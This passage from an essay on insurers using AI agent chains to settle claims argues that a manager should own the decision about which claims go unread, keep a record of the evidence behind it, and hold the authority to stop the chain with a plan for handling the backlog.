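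It is less clear who inside the insurer should be held accountable. The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *'Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not'*, comes from a report by Accenture and the Wharton School, which warns that the people running AI agents are falling behind. MIT CISR (2026), a research centre for business technology, describes a choice between keeping people in the loop to maintain trust, which creates bottlenecks, and relying on agents that companies can't verify, which creates liability. An insurer could end up with both problems if it makes a clerk approve every letter. She would slow the work down, catch few mistakes, and take the blame for those she missed, even though she had only a minute per letter and no form.

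Responsibility is better placed with the manager who decides what goes unread. She should record which kinds of claim the chain may settle alone, what evidence supports that decision, and when she will review it. An investigator looking into the burst-pipe refusal could then ask whether it was reasonable to leave such letters unread, given what the audits had found.

The manager also needs the authority to stop the chain and a plan for handling claims while it is stopped. If a claim takes half an hour to process by hand, stopping for one day leaves 5,000 hours of work. She should decide beforehand which claims can wait and which can't, such as a claim for a flooded house.
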